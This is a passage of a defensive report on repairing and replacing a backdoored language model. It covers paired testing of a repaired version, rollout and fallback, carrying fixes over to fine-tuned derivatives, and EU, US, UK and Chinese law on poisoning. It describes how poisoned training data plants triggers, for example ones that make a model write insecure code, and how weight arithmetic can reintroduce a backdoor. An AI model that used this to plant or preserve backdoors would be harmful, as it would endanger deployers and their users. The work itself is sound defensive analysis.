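The new model scored 2 points lower, a difference of only 1.1 standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.5, so the drop could be sampling noise, and the new model could even be slightly better.

This formula treats the scores as if each model had answered a different set of 500 requests. Because both models answered the same ones, the firm can learn more by comparing the answers case by case, which is known as a paired comparison. It might find:

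| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 446 | 14 |
| Old model wrong | 4 | 36 |

The old and new models differ on only 18 cases, and the old one did better on 14 of them. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3 percent of the time. The new model is therefore probably worse.

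A paired comparison won't always settle the question. The scores would also be 92 and 90 percent if the models differed on 40 cases and the old one did better on 25 of them. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 15 percent of the time, so it is much weaker evidence.

Pairing can also reduce the number of cases the firm needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss of 2 points, it would need about 3,200 cases per model if it compared only the overall scores. If the models disagreed as rarely as in the table, about 700 paired cases would be enough.

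Someone should read the 14 cases that got worse. If most of them are database queries, the firm could have a person check those and use the new model for everything else. If they have nothing in common, the firm has to decide whether the general loss is acceptable.

That decision depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose the firm sends the model 10,000 requests a week and each extra wrong answer costs $5 to correct. A 2-point loss would mean 200 more wrong answers, costing $1,000 a week. If an attack through the backdoor would cost $500,000, the firm should switch when it thinks the weekly chance of an attack is higher than:

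$1,000 / $500,000 = 0.2 percent

If a mitigation would stop nine out of ten attacks, the threshold rises to 2 percent a week, and the firm has more reason to keep testing. The firm can't know the real chance of an attack, but can expect it to rise sharply when Tarnbrook publishes the trigger on 7 December. A firm that couldn't survive a $500,000 loss should switch sooner than this calculation suggests.

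### Steps 7 and 8: switch gradually and keep a safe way back

The seventh step is to send a small share of real requests to the new model. Cesarano and Monperrus describe software that splits traffic between versions without changing either model, so the firm can increase or reduce the share by changing a setting.

If the new model received 5 percent of 10,000 weekly requests, it would answer 500 a week. This should be enough to reveal crashes or unusable answers, but collecting the 3,200 answers needed to detect a 2-point loss would take more than six weeks. During that time, the poisoned model would still answer 95 percent of requests. A security fix therefore needs a faster schedule than an ordinary upgrade, perhaps 5 percent of requests on the first day, half on the second and all of them after that.

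If it can afford the extra computing, the firm could instead send every request to both models for a few days and use only the old model's answers. This would let it compare the two models on the same real requests without exposing anyone to the new model's mistakes.

Other parts of the system may have to change with the model. An adapter needs the exact model it was trained on, and a prompt may rely on answers in a certain format. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no standard tool records or enforces these dependencies, and that a mismatch often makes the answers worse without causing an error. The firm should therefore test, install and roll back the model and these parts together.

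The eighth step is to prepare a fallback that doesn't restore the backdoor. Firms usually respond to a bad update by reinstalling the previous version, and some systems do this automatically when errors increase, but here the previous version is poisoned. The firm should remove versions 1.2 and 1.3 from the list its software can restore, and fall back on version 1.1, another developer's model or a manual process.

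Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, advises organisations to back up model weights as rigorously as databases. When an organisation replaces a poisoned model, its recent backups will still contain the poisoned weights, so it should label them clearly and keep one copy offline as evidence until the investigation ends.

### Step 9: record the decision

The firm should record the files it installed, the test results, who approved the change and why. If it decided to wait, it should record which mitigation is in place and when someone will reconsider. People often don't document model changes. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found documentation for 38 percent of them, compared with 67 percent in a sample of library changes.

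If the firm follows the UK government's code of practice, it must also proactively inform its users of security-relevant updates (10.2.2). Some users may have to review software code that the old model wrote.

### The comparison with open-source software

Much of this procedure comes from ordinary software maintenance. The table shows where the comparison holds.

| Part of the update | Open-source software | Models | Carries over? |
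|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Tools read a list of libraries from the project's files | People may have to trace models, data and adapters by hand | Yes, with more work |
| Pinning | A lockfile fixes the exact version of every library | A commit or hash fixes the model, but no standard file covers the whole system | Mostly |
| Signatures | Prove who released the file | Prove the same thing | Yes |
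| Staged release | Often reveals crashes and error messages | Reveals those too, but a wrong answer may look normal | Mostly |
| Reviewing the change | Programmers can read the lines that changed | Retraining can change billions of numbers | No |
| Predicting the effects | A small fix usually affects one function | A repair can alter answers on unrelated subjects | No |
| Proving that the fix works | Anyone can repeat the attack and see in the code why it fails | The known trigger may fail while another still works | No |

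Hugging Face's fix for the diffusers library moved the security check to the step where the library loads outside code, and any programmer could read the change.

Outsiders can also check some software through a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets a file identical to the official one. They can't do this with a retrained model, because a second training run produces different weights. They could do something similar with a repair that edits the weights directly, such as NEEDLE, if the developer published the calculation. They would apply it to the old model and see whether the result matched the developer's new one. A match would show exactly what the developer had changed, but not whether the change had removed the whole backdoor.

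Software updates can be dangerous too. In early 2026, attackers compromised the build system of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, and published a backdoored release. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that files from a compromised build system can still carry valid signatures. People still accept automatic software updates because most are safe and delaying them carries known risks. There is no comparable experience with repairs to poisoned models, so deployers have less reason to install them without checking them first.

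### When the supplier sets the date

A customer using a hosted model gets the repair when the supplier replaces the model, and may not be able to test the new version first.

Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months. A customer whose product depended on that ability would have had to adjust its prompts or find another model. The customer could undo its own changes, but could restore the old model only if the supplier still offered it.

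The UK government's code recommends versioned access, with which a supplier could offer the repaired version immediately, block the trigger on the old version and give a firm date for switching that version off. If the supplier can't block the trigger reliably, it should replace the old version at once, even though some customers' products will need adjusting.

Customers can prepare by running their 500 test cases regularly and saving the answers. Once the supplier has switched the old model off, those saved answers are the only way to make a paired comparison with the new one. Running the tests every week would also help customers notice changes that the supplier didn't announce. Customers should also test a second supplier's model in advance, in case the new version can't do the job.

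## How fixes reach or miss fine-tuned and converted copies

When Tarnbrook, the invented company, releases version 1.3.1 of its model, the copies that other people made from version 1.3 do not change. Someone may have fine-tuned one to write Turkish documentation, merged another with a different model or compressed a third to run on a laptop. Each copy has its own weights, so it can keep the backdoor until someone changes or replaces those weights.

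Software is often easier to repair than a fine-tuned model. A program usually loads its libraries as separate files, so replacing a faulty library repairs the program. A fine-tuned model is more like a program whose author pasted in the library's code and edited it throughout, so fixing the original library doesn't repair the program.

### What each kind of copy needs

| Derivative | How to carry the repair over | What this takes |
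|---|---|---|
| Converted or compressed copy | Repeat the conversion on the repaired model | The conversion program and its settings |
| LoRA, a small file of extra weights used alongside the original model | Attach it to the repaired model and test it; retrain it if necessary | The file, and sometimes its training data |
| Fine-tuned model | Repeat the fine-tuning, or add the old change in weights to the repaired model | The training data, or the weights before and after fine-tuning |
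| Merged model | Repeat the merge with the repaired model | All the original models and the recipe for combining them |

Converted copies are the simplest to replace. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that converting the same file twice typically gives identical results. The firm with a compressed version on 14 laptops can compress version 1.3.1 itself and replace all 14 copies, without waiting for a new one from the stranger it may have downloaded the old one from.

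Finding the copies that need repair requires knowing which models they came from. A merged model has several parents, often from different organisations. Cesarano and Monperrus say that SLSA and in-toto, the main systems for recording how software was built, cannot represent this kind of lineage.

### Who is responsible for a modified copy

Under the UK code, an adapter has a developer's duty to provide updates for its derivative. This makes practical sense, because Tarnbrook doesn't have the adapter's training data and may not know that the derivative exists. Tarnbrook's job is to repair its own model and publish a warning that adapters can act on. (Modifying a model can also shift legal duties.)

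The arrangement fails when the adapter has stopped maintaining the derivative. A student who uploaded a fine-tuned model two years ago may never see Tarnbrook's advisory. The code doesn't appear to pass the student's duty to anyone else, and model hubs are probably outside its scope. The fix is then left to the deployer, which can switch to a maintained model or repair the copy itself. If it repairs the copy, it takes on the same duty as the student.

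A hub could reduce the problem by putting Tarnbrook's warning on the page of every model listed as a derivative of version 1.2 or 1.3. This would reach people who visit the page of an abandoned derivative, but it would miss derivatives with no listed parent.

### How widely flagged models spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced where models appeared despite public security warnings. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They then searched for them in public GitHub code, in software packages, among the declared parents of other models and in applications hosted on Hugging Face.

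| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Some of these references are harmless. The most frequently referenced model was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses to test software. The most referenced ordinary model was a sentiment classifier, with 594 references in 449 repositories. It also appeared in 82 applications and had 24 fine-tuned derivatives, only four of which had moved to the safer Safetensors format.

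A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, but the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run.

Only 3,765 of the flagged models (22.2 percent) named a parent model. Many of the others may be originals, but a search of declared parents would miss any derivative whose uploader left that field blank.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of loading the models. Some programs passed the model's name straight to a loading function, while others stored it in a variable first or loaded the model only after checking a practical condition, such as whether the computer already had a copy. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

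In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that met the conditions for its flaw. In 261 of these, the programmer had omitted or turned off a safeguard against unsafe files. In another 272, the loading function had no such safeguard.

The flags mostly concern unsafe files, not poisoned training data. Nguyen and colleagues examined the flaws in 289 models from the code analysis. Protect AI had flagged 237 for files that could run code when loaded and 59 for unsafe operations at a later stage, with some models in both groups. It had flagged none for backdoors, and its scanner doesn't cover data poisoning.

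The study therefore doesn't estimate how many poisoned models are in use. It is better evidence of how people respond to warnings, since thousands of projects referenced flagged models and the common loading patterns had no checks. An advisory about poisoning could easily go unnoticed in the same way. However, some programmers may have known about a flag and decided that it didn't matter, and they might take a backdoor more seriously if a developer had confirmed it.

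The figures for derivatives are also a poor guide to how a backdoor would spread. Protect AI had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives, but malicious code in a Pickle file disappears when someone saves only the weights in Safetensors format. A backdoor in the weights would survive that conversion and could survive fine-tuning, so it might affect a much larger share of derivatives.

For ordinary software libraries, tools such as npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's components with a list of known flaws and alert the programmer to any matches. Models have no mature equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues found that many programs, across different frameworks, download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so adding a check for known flaws to those functions could protect many users at once.

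### The LAION-5B dataset

The effects of bad training data in LAION-5B, the image dataset behind Stable Diffusion, outlasted the correction. The contamination came from automatic collection rather than an attack. LAION, a German non-profit, had gathered links to images from the public web, and some led to child sexual abuse material.

The Stanford Internet Observatory reported the material in December 2023, and LAION took the dataset offline that month. On 30 August 2024 LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

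The new version of LAION-5B helped people who were about to train a model, but it did not change existing models. LAION-5B contained links and captions, not images, so developers who had already downloaded the images still had them. The company Runway did not remove its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face until August 2024, and other people's copies and derivatives stayed in circulation after that.

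The case shows how slowly a correction can spread, but not how well one would work on a backdoor, because there was no trigger to test. An image generator can also combine what it learned from different pictures, so retraining Stable Diffusion without the illegal images might not have removed its ability to produce similar ones.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

The most dependable option for an organisation that fine-tuned a poisoned model is to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model, as long as its own data is clean. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training one LoRA takes about four hours on one GPU. At $2 per GPU-hour, retraining would cost about $8 for a single LoRA and $16,000 for a provider with 2,000 of them.

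Missing data may be a bigger obstacle. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, note that privacy rules or storage limits can make the original fine-tuning data unavailable. If whoever fine-tuned the copy has abandoned it, it may be that no one else ever had the data.

A LoRA looks easier to move because it is separate from the model. For an input *x*, a layer with weights *W* normally produces *Wx*, and the LoRA adds a correction:

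output = *Wx* + *BAx*

The organisation that adapted the model trained *B* and *A*, which are small tables of numbers, and left *W* unchanged. In an example from *Heirloom* (2026), the tables contain 17.4 million numbers in total, compared with 1.7 billion in the original model. The organisation can attach the file containing these tables to the repaired model in minutes.

But the adapter trained *B* and *A* to work with the old *W*. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model further on medical papers, product reviews and other text, then attached a LoRA made for the original. The LoRA worked less well than it had on the original, though the new model still performed better with it than without it. If the new model has a different structure, the old LoRA may not fit. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that LoRAs for the image generator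 Stable Diffusion XL can't be attached directly to a smaller model made from it. A repair rarely changes the structure, so this matters mainly to adapters who must switch models because the developer never repaired the old one.

### Adding the old change to the repaired model

An adapter without the data can reuse the fine-tuning it has already done. It subtracts the old base model's weights from the derivative's, which leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made, and adds those changes to the repaired base:

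new derivative = repaired base + (old derivative − old base)

Suppose a tiny model decides on loans by multiplying each of three inputs by a weight and adding the results. It approves the loan if the total is above zero. The third input is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Old base | Old derivative | Change from fine-tuning | Repaired base | New derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
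| Income | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Debt | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Trigger | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1, the old derivative's total is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so it refuses the loan. The trigger adds 0.7, raising the total to 0.6, so the model approves it. The new derivative keeps the stricter treatment of debt from fine-tuning but no longer has the backdoor. Its total is −0.2 without the trigger and −0.3 with it, so it refuses the loan either way.

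The method can also bring a backdoor back. If fine-tuning had raised the trigger's weight from 0.8 to 1.2, adding that change of 0.4 to the repaired base would give the trigger a weight of 0.4. The total for the same applicant would then be 0.2, enough for approval. Fine-tuning might raise the weight this way if the adapter's own data contained some of the same poison.

Large models are also less predictable than this example because their layers feed into one another. The effects of two changes don't simply add up, so whoever adapts the model has to test the result.

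The method needs only three sets of weights, so a deployer could use it on an abandoned open-weight derivative. It would need the old base, which Tarnbrook has withdrawn. The same formula can be written another way:

new derivative = old derivative + (repaired base − old base)

Tarnbrook could therefore publish the part in brackets as a patch for anyone with a derivative. But anyone could then subtract the patch from version 1.3.1 to recover the poisoned version 1.3, so it would be safer to give the patch only to adapters and deployers who ask for it.

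### How well the skill survives

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They took the changes that had turned the raw version 3.0 into an assistant and added them to the raw version 3.1. This raised version 3.1's score on school maths problems from 56.6 to 79.8 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for Meta's own version 3.1 assistant. On harder maths, the modified model scored only 29.9 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Meta's assistant, but it was slightly better at following instructions.

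In a test closer to an adapter's situation, the researchers fine-tuned the version 3.0 assistant in Turkish and transferred the changes to version 3.1. Version 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 percent, matching the fine-tuned version 3.0. The same procedure helped less in Malagasy and not at all in Sinhala, where version 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned version 3.0.

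The method works best when the two base models are similar. Lin and colleagues tested it on checkpoints from the training of an Olmo model. When they moved maths fine-tuning between two late checkpoints, the resulting model scored 77.1 percent, slightly better than fine-tuning the later checkpoint directly. Moving the changes from a much earlier checkpoint to the last one lowered the last checkpoint's score from 65.5 to 19.6 percent. Further fine-tuning raised it to 78.6 percent, but that is possible only if the fine-tuning data still exists.

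Fixes are even harder to transfer between models that developers trained separately. Rinaldi and colleagues used two image models with the same structure but different training data. Adding one model's fine-tuning changes to the other made it 22 percentage points worse at reading house numbers than it had been without fine-tuning. Separately trained models can store the same feature in different places, so the changes may alter the wrong weights. When the researchers rearranged the changes to match the new model before adding them, it scored only 3.6 points higher than it had without fine-tuning.

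Retraining from random weights is the surest repair, but organisations that adapted the old model can't easily move their work to the new one. Tarnbrook mostly avoids this problem because it repeated only the fine-tuning, so the new weights should be fairly close to those of version 1.3. A developer that has to retrain completely should tell those organisations that they will probably have to repeat their fine-tuning.

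### How well the repair survives

Lin and colleagues measured whether skills carried over but did not test whether a backdoor stayed out. No published study appears to have tested the full sequence of poisoning a base model, fine-tuning it, repairing the base and transferring the fine-tuning to the repaired base.

The closest evidence comes from Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They trained a poisoned image model further on pictures containing the trigger and recorded how its weights changed. This change isolated the backdoor's effect on the weights, so subtracting it from the model removed the backdoor.

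They calculated this change on a model trained on one set of images, then subtracted it from models trained on two other sets and poisoned with the same kind of trigger. Across six tests, the attack's success rate fell from 91–100 percent to about 5 percent or less. Most of the models kept at least 92 percent of their accuracy on clean images, but one model's accuracy fell from 75 to 63 percent.

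A repair can therefore work on a model other than the one it was made for. But Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned each model separately, so none had inherited its backdoor from a poisoned base model. They also knew the trigger, and the backdoors were simple, making the models misclassify images. A backdoor that makes a language model write subtly insecure code could behave differently.

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's training to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it to. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) calculated one patch from the original assistant model and applied it to many public derivatives without any further training. The patch recovered about 55 percent of the lost performance for a group of small Llama derivatives and 36 percent for a group of Qwen derivatives, averaged over tests of safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general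 ability.

The percentages are for lost safety training, so they don't predict how well a patch would remove a planted backdoor. The delivery method could still be useful. A developer would make one small file for each base model, and anyone with a derivative could attach it, test it and remove it if it did harm.

Whichever method an adapter uses, it should try the trigger on the old derivative before testing the new one. If the old derivative writes insecure code in 150 of 200 tests and the new one in none, the repair has carried over, at least for that trigger. If the new one still writes insecure code in 20 tests, the adapter can train it to ignore the trigger or start again from version 1.3.1. If neither derivative responds to the trigger, the earlier fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor, or the tests may be unlike the requests that set it off. These tests require the trigger, so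 Tarnbrook should offer it to adapters as well as deployers.

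## Legal duties, liability and contracts

Most of the duties described so far are voluntary, although a court may treat a published code or standard as evidence of what a careful company would do. The binding rules come mainly from general laws on AI, product security and defective products, and few of them mention poisoning.

The European Union has the most detailed rules, but many do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

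| EU law | In force by early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models (August 2025) and fines for breaching them (August 2026) | High-risk uses such as credit scoring: 2 December 2027. Safety parts of products such as medical devices: 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws (11 September 2026) | Most other duties: 11 December 2027 |
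| Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Products that reach the market or go into use from 9 December 2026 |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. Article 15 explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and resolve poisoning of training data or of pre-trained components, such as a model downloaded from a hub. The act does not define how much checking is appropriate. A provider that screened its data and kept good records might comply even if it missed a backdoor, since no known method finds them all.

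Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and must inform deployers. Because the provider can disable the system, not having a fix does not excuse leaving a poisoned model in use.

Unlike the UK code, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report some suspicious behaviour. They must monitor these systems and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay.

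According to Legal 500, these duties will apply to a system already in use when they start only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems for public authorities have their own deadline.) It isn't clear whether installing a repaired model would count as such a change. Retraining the same model without the poisoned data probably wouldn't, but switching to another developer's model might. An organisation could therefore have a legal reason to delay replacing a poisoned model.

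### When an adapter becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, deployers can take on a provider's duties by rebranding a system, substantially modifying it or repurposing it for a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A bank that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to assess loan applicants will therefore have to meet Articles 15 and 20 itself.

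The bank does not necessarily become the provider of the underlying model. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission suggested that an organisation becomes the provider when it modifies a model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold is about 2.1 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The bank would be responsible for its loan system, and the original developer would remain responsible for the model.

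Article 25 also requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this means the developer of an open-weight language model needs a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the developer may not know who those companies are. A standard licence is a written agreement, but it rarely promises any help.

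### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation requirements but must still publish the summary.

The Commission's template for the summary calls for a list of the top 10 percent of web domains from which a developer collected content, ranked by the amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. The list could help a deployer find out whether a model was trained on a large website that an attacker had altered, but it would probably not reveal a small site that an attacker set up to plant 250 documents.

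Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models against attack, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention poisoning, so developers have to decide whether to include it in their risk assessments.

### Whether weights are software and poisoning is a vulnerability

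The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says that computer code generally means machine code or source code. Model weights are neither, so a file containing only weights may not count as software. It may not count as a component either, because the Act requires a component to be software or hardware.

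The argument for including weights is that they determine what the program does, and excluding them would leave out the part of an AI product that attackers can poison. The question is still open, and the Commission has said it may issue separate guidance on how the act fits with the AI Act.

It matters less once someone builds the model into a product. The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components. A vulnerability is a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a backdoor with a trigger fits that description well. The act's recitals on high-risk systems also name data poisoning as an AI-specific vulnerability. Poisoning that makes a model favour one company's products is a less obvious fit, because nobody needs to exploit it afterwards.

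Hosted models are mostly outside the act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) exclude standalone software that runs as an online service. The act does cover an online service if a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for developing the service. A phone app that relies on its maker's own model server could therefore bring that server within the act.

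### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

From December 2027, manufacturers must check components from other suppliers, including free components. The recitals suggest looking at a component's update history, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. Those databases rarely cover poisoned models, so a manufacturer that uses another supplier's model will have to rely more on testing it and checking where it came from.

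A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must share any fix it has developed. A company that discovered a backdoor in a free model inside its product could no longer switch to another model without reporting the backdoor. But if weights don't count as software, the model's developer could argue that it had not supplied a component, which would leave this duty uncertain too.

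Manufacturers must also provide free security updates during a support period, normally at least five years, and keep them separate from new features where technically feasible. The act generally requires automatic updates, but not for components, or for products meant for professional networks where an automatic update could disrupt operations.

The reporting duties already apply. A manufacturer must report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. Tarnbrook, the invented developer, knew of no attacks when it published its advisory, so it would not have had to report the backdoor on this ground. The poisoning of its training data might still count as a severe security incident,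 which must also be reported within 24 hours.

### Free models, stewards and hubs

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its developer does not use to make money, but an open-weight model may not qualify. The act's definition requires open source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software. Meta's Llama licence restricts some uses, so it probably fails the licence requirement. The more permissive Apache licence meets it, but nobody has settled whether a model's "source code" is the weights, the training program or the training data.

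Free release is also hard to separate from commercial activity. A company might give away a model's weights and earn money from a hosted version. The recitals give software that draws users to a paid platform as an example of commercial activity, but they also treat free software as non-commercial if its maker doesn't monetise it. A developer could cite either passage to support its position.

Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software for commercial use, such as some foundations, can be "stewards". Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, including having a security policy and cooperating with regulators, and the act exempts them from fines. A hub that only hosts other people's models does not count as supplying them under the act. A poisoned copy can therefore be hosted on a site that has neither a manufacturer's duties nor a steward's.

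### Liability for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. Member states have to put the directive into national law, and Mondaq reports that Germany's version is due to take effect on 9 December 2026.

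Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it online, and AI system providers count as manufacturers. But the recital explaining this, reproduced by Lexaris, does not count information or "the mere source code of software" as products. A working loan system is clearly a product, while a weights file on its own is harder to classify, as it is under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Several of the directive's rules suit cases of poisoning:

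- The attacker's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, which could include training records. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to disprove it.
- A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

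Cohere could not explain the odd behaviour of Alibaba's Qwen model without the model's training data. An injured person would face the same difficulty, so the disclosure rules may help claimants more than the new definition of a product does.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of necessary safety updates that were within its control. This rule matters less for poisoned training data, because the backdoor is already in the model at release. The developer's better defence is that nobody could have discovered the backdoor, given scientific knowledge at the time. That argument would be more convincing if the trigger were an arbitrary secret phrase than if an ordinary scanner could find it. Member states can remove this defence.

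The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as the cost of a wrongly refused loan. A claimant has to show that the old version of a model was unsafe, because the existence of a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

### Who pays when the model was free

The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds the software into a product. PwC likewise reads the German bill as making a company liable for faults in free software that it integrates. A student who released a poisoned model as a hobby could owe nothing, while a company that sold an app containing the model would have to compensate the people the app injured.

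When a component's developer is also liable, the company can usually try to recover some of the money from that developer. The company loses that right if the developer was a small business when it supplied the software and the company agreed by contract to waive the claim. A start-up that sells a model might well ask for such a waiver.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it to use can also become liable as its manufacturer. They have a defence if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect. This could be easier to prove for a LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, than for full fine-tuning, which can alter all of them. But a LoRA still changes the model's output, and no court has yet decided how to divide a model into parts.

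### The United States

An injured person in the US would often sue for negligence, which requires proof that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. The earlier firm made a similar comparison when it weighed extra errors against the risk of an attack, but in negligence *L* is the harm to other people. Courts seldom have exact figures, but under this formula a public warning is important because it makes the danger foreseeable, and publishing the trigger raises *P*.

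Negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses between strangers. Product liability may not help either, because American courts disagree about when software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app's design proceed, but that was an early ruling in one case.

The Equifax data breach is a useful precedent for companies that install updates late. In March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package. A patch was available, but Equifax, a credit-reporting company, left one system unpatched, and attackers took data on about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities. A company with a poisoned model could argue that a repaired model needs more testing than an ordinary patch, but that wouldn't excuse failing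 to limit the poisoned model's access in the meantime.

Some industries have their own rules. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if a model made the assessment, and makers of connected medical devices must have plans for dealing with flaws after sale. Government buyers can also set terms in their contracts. In its defence act for 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering supply-chain risks including data poisoning.

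California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover poisoning only in limited cases. They apply to developers of models trained with the most computing power and focus on catastrophic harm, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Californian law also covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury. Whether data poisoning qualifies is debatable, because the developer's own training program changes the weights. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law would cover an ordinary backdoor in a small open-weight model.

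### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law that requires developers to repair a poisoned model. Negligence law works much as it does in the US, with similar limits on claims for financial losses. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective goods without proof of carelessness, but it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as goods. The Law Commission began a review of this law in 2025.

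For many deployers, rules on data and financial services will matter more. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million in 2025 after a ransomware attack, citing poor patch management among other failings. The Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and a firm will find it harder to argue that harm was unforeseeable after a developer has published a warning.

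A public body or company can make the UK government's code binding by writing it into a contract. The contract should also set deadlines and define the code's phrase "where possible".

### China

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and take steps to improve its quality. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee adds that providers should keep collection records and reject a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.

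That threshold is far too high to catch the poisoning that Souly and colleagues tested. A source with a million pages could contain all 250 of their documents and be only 0.025 percent poisoned. The documents also might not count as harmful, because the checks are mainly for prohibited subjects.

China's rules on software flaws, in force since 2021, require companies to report vulnerabilities in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Companies must also fix the flaws promptly and tell affected users. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they consult the company and the authorities. They also can't give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's supplier. It is unclear whether the rules cover model weights. If they do, a Chinese researcher who found a backdoor in a Chinese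 model could report it to the developer but couldn't privately warn a European bank that used it.

### What licences and standard terms promise

Developers usually license open-weight models "as is", without any warranty, and exclude as much liability as the law allows. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use, does both. Meta's Llama licences also require users to indemnify Meta, meaning to cover its costs, if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model.

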